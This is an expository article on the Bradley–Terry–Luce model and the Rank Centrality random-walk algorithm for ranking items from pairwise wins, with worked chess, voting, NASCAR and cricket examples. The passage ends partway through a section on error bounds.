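# Rank Centrality and the Bradley–Terry–Luce Model: Estimating Rankings from Pairwise Wins, and Their Use in Voting

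## What does the Bradley–Terry–Luce model say about wins and losses?

Rank Centrality is an algorithm that ranks items, such as chess players, wines or election candidates, from the results of contests between pairs of them. The input is the number of times each side won, for each pair that has met. The output is a positive score for each item, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) proposed the algorithm in *Rank Centrality* and proved that its scores come close to the true ones when wins and losses follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) probability model.

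Ranking items from pairwise results is difficult for three reasons. First, the results can contradict each other. If one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, no ranking of the three items agrees with everybody. Second, results are often missing, because a hundred items make 4,950 pairs and few organisers can arrange that many comparisons. Third, win totals can mislead when schedules differ, since eight wins over beginners may be weaker evidence of skill than five over masters. In a model that includes chance, occasional upsets are expected, and a result between two items can provide information about a third.

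### One number for each item

The BTL model attaches to each item $i$ a positive number $w_i$, its score. When items $i$ and $j$ meet,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item with three times the other's score wins three times in four. The model has no draws, and the chance of winning depends only on the two scores, so it doesn't account for home advantage or a style that works well against a particular opponent.

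If three chess players, P, Q and R, have scores of 4, 2 and 1, P beats Q with probability 4/6, or two thirds. Q beats R with the same probability, because Q's score is also double R's. P beats R with probability 4/5. If each pair plays thirty games, the results should be roughly 20–10 for P against Q, 20–10 for Q against R, and 24–6 for P against R, so even the weakest player should win some games against the strongest.

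*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about twenty ways to arrive at this formula. A sudden-death play-off is perhaps the easiest to picture. Two teams score goals at random moments, at steady average rates $w_i$ and $w_j$, and the first goal wins. Team $i$ wins with probability $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$.

Statisticians often put the model on a logarithmic scale. With $u_i = \log w_i$,

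$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}},$$

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two values. The natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1 are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so P leads Q by as much as Q leads R, and equal leads mean equal odds. One convenience of this form, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, point out, is that $u$ can be any number at all, while $w$ has to stay positive.

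The logarithmic form also shows how BTL relates to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the one most similar to it. In both models, each item's performance on the day is $u$ plus a random error, and the better performance wins. The errors have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in Thurstone–Mosteller and a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, in BTL. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly, so the choice between them makes little practical difference.

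The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 for rating chess players, and called the scores *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from a general principle of choice, so the model also bears his name. Researchers have since applied it to wine tastings, journal citations, animal behaviour and the training of language models.

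### What the results can settle

The probabilities depend only on the ratios of the scores. Scores of 40, 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, since the factor of ten cancels, so no amount of data could distinguish the two sets. Negahban and colleagues therefore scale the scores to sum to 1, which turns 4, 2 and 1 into 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

We can estimate the ratio between the scores of two items that never met if a chain of meetings connects them. In the comparison graph, each item is a node, and an edge joins any two items that have met. If P has played Q and Q has played R, the results give estimates of $w_P/w_Q$ and $w_Q/w_R$, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of $w_P/w_R$. Only 99 well-chosen pairs are needed to connect a hundred items. But if the graph splits into two pieces, such as an Argentine league and a Japanese league whose clubs never meet, multiplying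 every Japanese score by a million doesn't change the win probabilities within either league. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) prove more generally that choice data determine the scores within each connected group up to a common factor, but don't determine the ratios between groups.

With a finite number of results, a club may have won all its games. It then has no finite best-fitting score, because a larger score always fits better. Hamilton and colleagues rule this out with a condition that Ford set out in 1957. It requires that, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

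The model also assumes that, given the scores, the result of one comparison does not affect the next. If P has just lost four games in a row to R, P's chance of winning the fifth is still 4/5, because the formula leaves out fatigue, nerves and learning. Fang and colleagues point out a less obvious part of the usual assumption, which is that the choice of pairs does not depend on how strong the items are. Many real schedules violate this. A knockout tournament, for example, brings the strong players together in the late rounds because they are strong.

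### The product rule

Divide the chance that $i$ beats $j$ by the chance that $j$ beats $i$, and the shared denominator drops out. The odds are simply $w_i/w_j$. Going round any three items, the odds then multiply to 1:

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \times \frac{w_j}{w_k} \times \frac{w_k}{w_i} = 1.$$

This is the product rule. For the three chess players the odds are 2, 2 and 1/4.

Under the BTL model, a cycle of results is exactly as probable as its reverse. P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or 4/45. The reverse cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 4/45. So if each pair plays a single game, the results form a cycle about 18 per cent of the time, even though the model holds perfectly and P is the best player. A few contradictory results are therefore no evidence against BTL, but repeated cycles in the same direction would be.

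Conversely, any table of win probabilities that obeys the product rule for every three items, with none equal to 0 or 1, fits the BTL model. If one item $r$ has a score of 1 and every other item's score is its odds against $r$, the product rule for $i$, $j$ and $r$ makes the odds of $i$ against $j$ equal to $w_i/w_j$, which is the BTL formula. The product rule and the BTL formula are therefore the same assumption about the win probabilities. It is a strong assumption because, with ten items, nine ratios determine all 45 pairwise win probabilities, which could otherwise in principle take any values.

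The model rules out rock-paper-scissors cycles. If $i$ is the favourite against $j$, and $j$ against $k$, then $i$ must beat $k$ with a probability at least as high as the favourite's in either of the other two matches. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity.

Thomas Jech offered an argument for the rule in 1983, which Hamilton and colleagues retell. Suppose that $i$ and $k$ cannot meet, but both can play $j$. Count $i$ as ahead if $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, count $k$ as ahead if both results are reversed, and otherwise withhold judgement. The odds that $i$ rather than $k$ is counted as ahead are then the odds that $i$ beats $j$ times the odds that $j$ beats $k$, as the rule requires. Jech concluded that this was the "one and only one correct way" of comparing records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues find that a little bold, and they have a point.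 The argument makes the rule natural for comparing $i$ and $k$ through a third player, but it doesn't show that their results would follow the rule if they did meet.

When some pairs are missing, there may be no three items that have all been compared with each other. For example, four teams might play in a ring: first against second, second against third, third against fourth, and fourth against first. The four odds around the ring must still multiply to 1. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that scores fitting a table of choice probabilities exist exactly when the odds around every cycle in the table, of any length, multiply to 1.

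### Luce's choice axiom

Luce reached the same formula from choices among any number of options. His choice axiom concerns someone whose picks vary from one occasion to the next. The odds of picking one option over another, according to the axiom, do not change when other options join or leave the menu. If diners order the soup twice as often as the salad while there is also a pie, they still order it twice as often when the pie has run out. In symbols, let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of picking $i$ from the full menu $T$, and let $S$ be a shorter menu. Then

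$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Under Luce's choice axiom, each item's score can be its probability of being chosen from the full menu. The probability of choosing an item from a smaller menu is then its score divided by the sum of the scores of all items on that menu. For a menu of two, this is the BTL model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that the axiom cannot be tested if the data contain only pairs. With such data, only the product rule can be checked.

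The best-known objection to the axiom concerns similar options. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. The axiom requires the odds of car against red bus to stay at one to one, so each of the three options gets one third, as Bierlaire calculates in *Nested logit models*. One would instead expect the car to keep its share of 0.50 and each bus to get 0.25, the figures given in *Random Utility Models 2*, a set of Indiana University lecture slides.

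The bus example is less of a problem for the pairwise model than for the axiom. If the commuter does not care about colour, each pair drawn from car, red bus and blue bus splits evenly, and three equal scores describe that perfectly. The Indiana slides credit Debreu with an example that is a problem for the pairwise model too. A traveller is equally likely to choose Rome or Paris, but always chooses Paris plus one dollar over Paris alone. A dollar is too little to affect the choice between the cities, so the traveller is also equally likely to choose Rome or Paris plus a dollar. These two even splits require all three options to have equal scores, but equal scores would also make the choice between Paris and Paris plus a dollar an even split. So no BTL scores fit when two options are nearly identical and one is plainly a little better. Fang and colleagues observe that people still use the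 axiom because the mathematics is tractable.

### From pairs to full rankings

Voters often submit a ranking rather than separate pairwise comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model extends BTL to rankings. It fills first place by drawing an item with probability proportional to its score, then fills second place in the same way from the remaining items, and so on. For the chess players, the order P-Q-R has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, about 38 per cent. The reverse order, R-Q-P, has probability 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/21.

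Each pair in such a ranking obeys BTL. When the draw first picks either $i$ or $j$, their chances are in the ratio $w_i$ to $w_j$ regardless of what else is still in the pool, so the pick is $i$ with probability $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$. For example, Q finishes above R in the orders P-Q-R (8/21), Q-P-R (8/35) and Q-R-P (2/35). These probabilities sum to 2/3, which is also Q's chance of beating R in a single game.

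Pairwise results are no longer independent when they come from ballots. One ballot gives a result for every pair, and those results never form a cycle, whereas the results of three separate games between P, Q and R do so 18 per cent of the time. The 60 pairwise results from twenty ballots on three candidates are therefore not 60 independent pieces of evidence.

### An election with twenty voters

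Suppose twenty voters rank three candidates, A, B and C. A ballot of B-C-A, written best first, counts once for B over C, once for B over A and once for C over A. Adding these up over all the ballots gives the pairwise counts.

| Ballot | Voters | B over A | C over A | C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-C-A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B-A-C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A-B-C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C-B-A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
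| A-C-B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 12 | 11 |

B beats A by 16–4, C beats A by 12–8, and C beats B by 11–9. That makes C the Condorcet winner, the candidate whom a majority prefers in every one-on-one comparison. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that such a candidate should be elected. Todd and Volić (2026) note in *BallotRank* that an election has at most one Condorcet winner and may have none. For example, if three voters cast the ballots A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2–1.

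The Borda count ranks candidates by their total pairwise wins over all ballots. B has 16 + 9 = 25, C has 12 + 11 = 23 and A has 4 + 8 = 12, so B wins. The more familiar method of giving two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third produces the same totals, because a candidate earns one point for each rival ranked below. Counting only first places would leave B and C tied with eight each. Condorcet's test picks C because it ignores the size of a majority, and C beats both B and A. The Borda count includes the size, so B's 16 to 4 win over A is enough to put B ahead despite its 9 to 11 loss to C.

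These ballots do not fit the BTL model exactly. Going round from B to A to C and back to B, the odds are 16/4, 8/12 and 11/9. Under the model they would multiply to 1, but they multiply to about 3.3. If C's edge over B and B's lead over A both reflected true scores, C should have beaten A by roughly 17–3, but the count was 12–8. With only twenty voters, chance may account for part of the gap. No set of scores reproduces all three counts, so any scoring method can only approximate them. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the observed results most probable, while Rank Centrality takes them from the long-run behaviour of a random walk among the candidates.

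It is less clear what such a score measures. A chess player's score represents the strength the player brought to the tournament, and Todd and Volić describe Rank Centrality similarly, as a method whose results estimate qualities. In *Convergence Voting*, Bana, Jamroga and colleagues (2021) count ballots with a similar random walk but treat the score as a candidate's "aggregate popularity" and say explicitly that they are not looking for an estimator. When every voter ranks every candidate, the two methods give identical scores.

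## How does Rank Centrality turn win counts into scores?

Rank Centrality scores items using a random walk on the comparison graph, in which a token moves from item to item. At each step, the token can move to an item that has beaten the one it is on. It therefore moves to strong items often and leaves them rarely. An item's score is the long-run share of steps the token spends there.

### The algorithm

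The input is a win fraction for every pair that has met. In the notation of Negahban and colleagues, $a_{ij}$ is the fraction of meetings between $i$ and $j$ that $j$ won, so the subscripts run from loser to winner, which is also the direction in which the token moves. Let $d_{\max}$ be the largest number of opponents that any item has had. The token moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{d_{\max}} \quad (i \neq j), \qquad P_{ii} = 1 - \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ik}.$$

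If $i$ and $j$ have never been compared, $P_{ij}$ is zero. The entry $P_{ii}$, called a self-loop, is the probability that the token at $i$ stays there for a step.

You could carry out a step by hand with $d_{\max}$ slips of paper in a hat. Each opponent of the item holding the token has its name on one slip, and the rest are blank. You draw a slip. If it has a name on it, you pick one past game against that opponent at random, and move the token to the opponent if the opponent won. Otherwise the token stays.

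Take the three chess players P, Q and R, with true scores of 4, 2 and 1, and suppose that the win fractions match the BTL probabilities exactly. P loses to Q one time in three, and each player has two opponents, so the token moves from P to Q with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Q loses to P two times in three, which gives 1/3 for the opposite move. With the players numbered in order, $P_{12} = 1/6$ and $P_{21} = 1/3$. The whole transition matrix is:

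| From | To P | To Q | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11/15 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Q | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| R | 2/5 | 1/3 | 4/15 |

The algorithm then picks any starting distribution $p_0$ for the token and multiplies by the matrix again and again:

$$p_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i p_t(i)\, P_{ij}.$$

It stops when the numbers no longer change. From an equal start, the three players' shares develop like this:

| Step | P | Q | R |
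|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.307 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.287 | 0.143 |
| Limit | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

The shares converge to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which are the true scores scaled to sum to 1. After the first step, the shares are exactly proportional to the players' total wins. This happens whenever every pair has met equally often and the token is equally likely to start anywhere. The later steps adjust for opponents' strength.

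The calculation doesn't use the BTL formula, so Negahban, Oh and Shah call the algorithm "model independent" in *Iterative Ranking from Pair-wise Comparisons*, the first published version. The model is used only to assess whether the scores are right.

### Why perfect data give back the true scores

Suppose 420 tokens follow the walk at once, starting in proportion to the true scores, with 240 on P, 120 on Q and 60 on R. In an average step, 40 tokens move from P to Q (a sixth of 240) and 40 move from Q to P (a third of 120). Between P and R, 24 move each way, and between Q and R, 20 move each way. Because the flows between each pair are equal, the average number of tokens on each player doesn't change.

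The same cancellation works for any scores and any comparison graph. With perfect data, $a_{ij} = w_j/(w_i + w_j)$, and so

$$w_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \cdot \frac{w_i w_j}{w_i + w_j} = w_j P_{ji}.$$

The middle expression does not change when $i$ and $j$ swap places. Probabilists call the equation $w_i P_{ij} = w_j P_{ji}$ detailed balance. Adding it up over all $i$ gives

$$\sum_i w_i P_{ij} = w_j \sum_i P_{ji} = w_j,$$

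because each row of the matrix sums to 1. One more step of the walk therefore leaves the scores unchanged, which makes them, once scaled to sum to 1, a stationary distribution. If the comparison graph is connected, there is no other. Missing pairs do no harm, since their flows are zero in both directions.

Real win fractions are noisy, and no set of scores will balance every pair. The stationary distribution $\pi$ of the actual data meets a weaker demand: for each item, the total flow in equals the total flow out. Rearranging that condition gives

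$$\pi_i = \frac{\sum_j \pi_j\, a_{ji}}{\sum_j a_{ij}}.$$

The numerator adds up item $i$'s wins, each weighted by the score of the opponent it beat. The denominator adds up its losses, all weighted equally. An item can therefore earn a high score by beating strong opponents, beating many opponents or seldom losing. As the number of games per pair grows, the win fractions approach the BTL probabilities and $\pi$ approaches the true scores, at a rate that depends on the comparison graph.

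This equation no longer contains $d_{\max}$, so *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) defines the algorithm with any divisor $d$ large enough to keep the self-loops from going negative. A larger divisor makes the token move less often, so the calculation takes more steps, but it ends at the same scores as long as every row has the same divisor.

### What the self-loops do

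It is tempting to tidy up the matrix by dropping the self-loops and dividing each row by its own sum. The token then moves at every step, and it goes to each opponent in proportion to the losses against that opponent. On perfect BTL data, the stationary distribution of this rescaled walk is proportional to

$$w_i \sum_j \frac{w_j}{w_i + w_j},$$

where the sum runs over the opponents of $i$. To check this, multiply the expression by the rescaled probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. The sum cancels and leaves $w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j)$, which is again the same in both directions.

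The rescaled walk multiplies each true score by the item's expected losses, and weak items lose more. For P, Q and R, the expected losses are 8/15, 1 and 22/15. The scores come out at about 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26 instead of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so P is barely ahead of Q when it should have double Q's score.

The bias arises because the rescaled walk counts how often the token arrives at each item, whereas Rank Centrality counts how many steps it spends there. In the original walk, a token that reaches P stays for 3.75 steps on average, compared with 2 steps on Q and about 1.4 on R. The length of these stays provides much of the evidence that P is strong. The rescaled walk loses this evidence because it has no self-loops, so every visit lasts one step.

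Rescaling distorts the scores but still puts the items in the right order when every pair has met. On an incomplete graph, even the order can be wrong. Suppose P and R never play each other. P's expected losses fall to 1/3 and R's to 2/3, while Q still plays both and has expected losses of 1. The rescaled scores are 1/3 for P, 1/2 for Q and 1/6 for R. Q comes first because it had more opponents, although P is twice as strong and the data are perfect. Rank Centrality still returns 4/7 for P, 2/7 for Q and 1/7 for R.

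This smaller example shows a second use of the self-loops. Without them, the token alternates forever between Q and one of the other two, so repeated multiplication never settles, and 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 are only the long-run average shares of time the token spends at each item. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) points out that positive self-loops prevent such alternation.

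Todd and Volić met a related problem when designing BallotRank, a random walk for counting votes. Each candidate passes weight only to candidates who win a majority against them. Without self-loops, every member of a majority cycle got the same score, regardless of the size of the majorities. Todd and Volić broke these ties by adding self-loops that grow with a candidate's winning margins.

The name "rank centrality" does not always refer to the original matrix. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines "rank centrality scores" using a matrix with no self-loops and with each row divided by its own sum. On BTL data, this definition has the bias just described, so readers comparing published scores should check which matrix was used.

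### Four chains from web search

Random walks of this kind were already in use for combining rankings. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) proposed four Markov chains for merging the results of different search engines into one list. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its current position. All four chains move from a page towards pages that the search engines ranked higher.

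MC1 pools the pages that each engine ranks at least as high as the current page, then picks the next page at random from that pool. MC2 first picks one engine's list, then a page that this list ranks at least as high as the current one. MC3 also picks a list, then any page on it, but moves to that page only if the list ranks it higher than the current one. MC4 picks any page and moves to it if a majority of the lists that contain both pages rank it higher than the current one.

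On full rankings, MC3 and Rank Centrality give identical scores. Freund and Williamson (2015) write out the matrices in *Rank Aggregation*. MC3's probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is the fraction of rankings with $j$ above $i$, divided by the number of items $n$. Rank Centrality divides the same fraction by $n - 1$, but the scores don't change because the divisor is the same for every pair. Dwork and colleagues also noticed that one step of MC3, starting from equal scores, reproduces the Borda order, as the first step did for the chess players.

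The chains give different scores when the data are pairwise results and some pairs are missing. Negahban and colleagues translated all four chains into pairwise form for their experiments. The table shows the scores these versions give on perfect data for P, Q and R, where the correct scores are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The MC4 calculation counts only pairs that have met.

| Method | Chance of moving from $i$ to $j$ | All pairs meet | P and R never meet |
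|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | $a_{ij}$ divided by $d_{\max}$ | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 |
| MC1 | equal for every $j$ that has ever beaten $i$ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| MC2 | $a_{ij}$ divided by $i$'s total losses | 0.38, 0.36, 0.26 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 |
| MC3 | $a_{ij}$ divided by $i$'s number of opponents | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |
| MC4 | $1/n$ if $j$ won most games against $i$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

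MC2 is the rescaled walk. MC3 keeps its self-loops but uses a different divisor for each player, so it multiplies each player's true score by that player's number of opponents. MC4 doesn't account for the size of a majority and traps the token on the best player. MC1 doesn't use win fractions. With enough games, every player has beaten every opponent at least once, so MC1's scores depend only on the schedule.

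In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality's error kept shrinking as they added games per pair. The errors of the four chains levelled off, and some grew, which is less surprising given the table. When the researchers deleted pairs at random from an online poll about 67 political figures and institutions, MC2's ranking changed about as little as Rank Centrality's. But that test measured only stability, since nobody knew the true order.

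Dwork and colleagues designed the original chains for lists, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. The original MC2, applied literally to lists of two items, keeps a self-loop and becomes the same walk as MC3.

### From chess tables to PageRank

The idea that a win should count for more against a strong opponent is much older than web search. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces it to chess, where in 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed a way to refine tournament totals. Each player would receive the sum of the totals of everyone they had beaten, plus half the totals of those they had drawn with. One can repeat the calculation with each new set of totals.

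In 1895 Edmund Landau, later a famous number theorist, objected that the ranking depends on how often one repeats it. He proposed scores that the refinement leaves unchanged except for a common factor. If $m_{ij}$ counts the wins of $i$ over $j$, these scores satisfy

$$\sum_j m_{ij}\, r_j = \lambda r_i.$$

$r$ is an eigenvector of the win matrix, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Spectral ranking methods score items by an eigenvector, and Rank Centrality is one of them, with an eigenvalue of 1. Landau returned to the subject in 1915 with an example, taken from his letters with the mathematician Oskar Perron, in which small changes in the results produced paradoxical rankings. Vigna interprets this as Landau dismissing his own method.

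Others repeatedly rediscovered the method, including Teh-Hsing Wei in a 1952 Cambridge thesis. Sports statisticians know it as the Kendall–Wei ranking because Maurice Kendall discussed the thesis at length in 1955. In *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem and the Ranking of Football Teams*, Keener (1993) applied it to American college football, dividing each team's total by the number of games it had played.

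A Kendall–Wei score adds up the strengths of the opponents a player has beaten and does not divide by losses. With perfect data, the three chess players therefore score about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. The order is right, but P has only about twice R's score when it should have four times.

Keener came close to Rank Centrality later in the same article. He assumed the BTL formula, with ratings $r_i$ as the scores, and derived the detailed balance equations from it, in which $r_i$ times $i$'s chance of losing to $j$ equals $r_j$ times $j$'s chance of losing to $i$. With real game scores these equations contradict each other, so Keener looked for the ratings that minimized the sum of the squared discrepancies. Rank Centrality instead looks for scores that make each item's discrepancies add up to zero.

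PageRank, which Google used to order web pages, comes from a related line of work. In 1949 John Seeley argued that a person's popularity should depend on the popularity of those who like them. He divided each person's row in the table of who likes whom by its sum, so that everyone gives out the same total. In 1953 Leo Katz added a damping factor, which gives less weight to endorsements that arrive through long chains. PageRank combines both ideas. It imagines a surfer who usually follows a link from the current page, with each link equally likely, but occasionally jumps to a new page instead.

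For web links, dividing each row by its own sum makes sense, because a page with a thousand links should not have a thousand times the influence of a page with one. Web links also have no underlying BTL scores that the division could distort. Negahban and colleagues complain that researchers who propose spectral methods almost never explain when to prefer one matrix over another. They mention PageRank as an exception, since Altman and Tennenholtz showed in 2005 that it is the only method satisfying a certain set of axioms. The case for Rank Centrality's matrix is that it recovers the scores when the BTL model holds.

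### Unbeaten items and separate groups

With few games, the walk can get stuck on one player. If P, Q and R play each other only once, one of them wins both games about 82 per cent of the time. The token can never leave that player, who gets a score of 1 while the other two get 0. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) calculates that if each pair is compared once and the items are evenly spaced in strength, an unbeaten item becomes almost certain once the spacing is moderately large.

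In that case the stationary distribution is unique but nearly useless, because it doesn't rank the players below first place. If two unbeaten players have never met, the distribution is not unique, because the token gets stuck on one or the other with chances that depend on where it began. The same problem occurs when the comparison graph is in two disconnected pieces, since a token that starts among the Argentine clubs never reaches the Japanese ones.

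If the token can get from any item to any other by moving from losers to winners, the walk has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives every item a positive score. This is the same as Ford's condition for finite best-fitting scores, so when the data don't meet it, both Rank Centrality and plain maximum likelihood fail.

When the token got trapped in a set of items it couldn't leave, Dwork and colleagues ranked those items first, deleted them, and ran the walk again on the rest. This produces an order, but scores from separate runs are not on a common scale.

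Negahban and colleagues instead add a small number $\varepsilon$ to each side's win count. If $j$ has beaten $i$ in $n_{ij}$ games and lost $n_{ji}$, the transition probability becomes

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \cdot \frac{n_{ij} + \varepsilon}{n_{ij} + n_{ji} + 2\varepsilon}.$$

The effect is as if the two had played $2\varepsilon$ extra games and split them evenly. Statisticians call such a correction regularisation. In Bayesian terms, it amounts to starting with a belief that the two items are probably about equal and updating it with the results. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which Negahban and colleagues suggest as a default, one win in one game counts as a win fraction of 2/3, and thirty wins in thirty games count as 31/32, so even an item that won every game gets a win fraction below 1. Joining two leagues that never meet also requires adding $\varepsilon$ to pairs without any games,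 which treats each such pair as evenly matched.

Keener used the same formula with points in place of wins. A football team that won 3–0 got (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5 of the credit for the game instead of all of it. He had also noticed that a winless team has a Kendall–Wei score of zero, so a team is worse off beating it than not playing it.

*Can LLMs Rank?* uses a correction from PageRank in which the token jumps to a random item with probability 0.01 at each step. The jumps connect separate groups and let the token escape any trap. They left the rankings essentially unchanged when results were moderately noisy. Unlike the $\varepsilon$ correction, whose influence fades as games accumulate, the jumps keep pulling the scores slightly towards equality however much data there is.

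Regularisation can also correct a strange result that involves no trap. Suppose nineteen lists rank three items A-B-C and one ranks them C-A-B. Freund and Williamson use lists of this form to show that MC1, MC2 and MC3 can all put C above B, even though nineteen of the twenty lists rank B above C. Since these are full rankings, MC3's scores are also Rank Centrality's: about 0.951 for A, 0.026 for C and 0.023 for B. The token spends nearly all its time on A, and from there it can move only to C, because C beat A once and B never did. With $\varepsilon = 1$, B moves ahead of C, with a score of 0.079 to C's 0.048.

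### Racing drivers and cricket teams

Negahban and colleagues tried the correction on the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, with data that Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, had used before them. The season had 36 races with 43 drivers in each. Some of its 87 drivers entered every race and some only one. The researchers removed four who had finished last every time, and turned each race into pairwise results by counting a driver as the winner against everyone who finished behind. Some of the resulting ranks among the remaining 83 drivers were:

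| Driver | Races | Average place | Rank without correction | Rank with $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P. J. Jones | 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 11 |
| Scott Pruett | 1 | 4.00 | 2 | 12 |
| Tony Stewart | 36 | 12.61 | 3 | 1 |
| Mark Martin | 36 | 12.17 | 5 | 2 |
| Rusty Wallace | 36 | 13.17 | 6 | 3 |
| Morgan Shepherd | 5 | 41.20 | 78 | 83 |
| Christian Fittipaldi | 1 | 41.00 | 83 | 49 |

Without the correction, Jones and Pruett, who ran one race each, together hold 27 per cent of the total score. Jones finished fourth, so he lost to three drivers and beat nearly forty. The algorithm uses only win fractions, so one win in one race counts the same as thirty-six wins in thirty-six. The token can therefore reach Jones from almost everyone he raced, but it can move from him only to the three drivers who beat him. With $\varepsilon = 3$, a single win in one race counts as a fraction of 4/7 instead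 of 1, and the drivers with full seasons move to the top. Fittipaldi, who had one bad race, is no longer last, and Shepherd, who ran five races, takes his place.

The correction surely removes some real differences between drivers. Without it, the highest score in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest, but with $\varepsilon = 3$ it is less than four times the lowest. The analyst also has to judge how much correction to apply. A regularised maximum likelihood fit to the same data put Jones 23rd, so his place depends heavily on how much the analyst discounts a single good race.

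The other sporting example, one-day international cricket in 2012, covers 16 teams and 362 matches. Without the correction, Australia came first, narrowly ahead of South Africa. With $\varepsilon = 1$, England came first, Australia fell to fourth, and Scotland rose from twelfth to seventh. England and Scotland had each won 60 per cent of their matches, though Scotland had played only 15. England's uncorrected score was about fifty times Scotland's because wins over strong teams count for more. The correction reduced that ratio to about one and a half.

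## How many comparisons does it need?

When an organiser picks pairs at random, the number of comparisons that Rank Centrality needs per item grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Negahban and colleagues proved this, along with a lower bound showing that no method can improve much on that growth rate. But the constants in their theorems are so large that the theorems are a poor guide to how many comparisons to collect.

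The theorems bound the relative error of the scores. If $\tilde\pi$ stands for the true scores, scaled to sum to 1, and $\pi$ for the estimated ones, the relative error is

$$\frac{\|\pi - \tilde\pi\|}{\|\tilde\pi\|}, \qquad \text{where } \|x\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The three chess players have true scores of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, so estimates of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 have a relative error of about 4 per cent.

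### Pairs chosen at random

Suppose there are $n$ items, and the organiser includes each pair with probability $d/n$, independently of the other pairs. Each item then has about $d$ opponents. Every chosen pair meets $k$ times, so each item takes part in about $kd$ comparisons. Let $b$ be the dynamic range, which is the largest true score divided by the smallest. Theorem 2 states that

$$\frac{\|\pi - \tilde\pi\|}{\|\tilde\pi\|} \le 8C\, b^{5/2} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{kd}}$$

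with probability at least $1 - 10n^{-C/8}$, provided that $d \ge 10C^2 \log n$ and $kd \ge 128C^2 b^5 \log n$. The logarithms are natural, and $C$ is a constant of at least 8. With $C = 8$ and 10,000 items, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

According to this formula, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. An item that meets 60 opponents 10 times each has the same error bound as one that meets 20 opponents 30 times each, as long as $d$ is large enough. Going from 100 items to 10,000 doubles $\log n$, so each item needs twice as many comparisons for the same bound. The total number of comparisons grows as $n \log n$, while the number of possible pairs grows as $n^2$. For 10,000 items, $n \log n$ is about 92,000, and there are about 50 million pairs.

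With random pairs, any method needs at least about $n \log n$ comparisons, because with fewer, some items would have no results to rank them by. The chance that a particular item is in none of the chosen pairs is about $e^{-d}$, so the draw leaves out about $ne^{-d}$ items. If there are 100 items and $d$ is 3, about five are never compared. At $d = \log 100$, or 4.6, the expected number falls to about one, and at $d = 10$ it is only 0.003. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* points out that if $d$ is below $\log n$ by any fixed percentage, a large random graph almost certainly contains an item with no comparisons.

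This limit applies because the pairs are drawn at random. An organiser who chooses the pairs can connect 100 items with 99 pairs, but a random draw needs more than $\frac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 4.6 = 230$.

### The limit for any method

Even when the graph is connected, the results are still noisy. Theorem 3 concerns how much error this noise forces on every method. For any method, there are true scores with a dynamic range of at most $b$ for which the average relative error is at least

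$$\frac{b-1}{240\sqrt{10}\,(b+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{kd}}.$$

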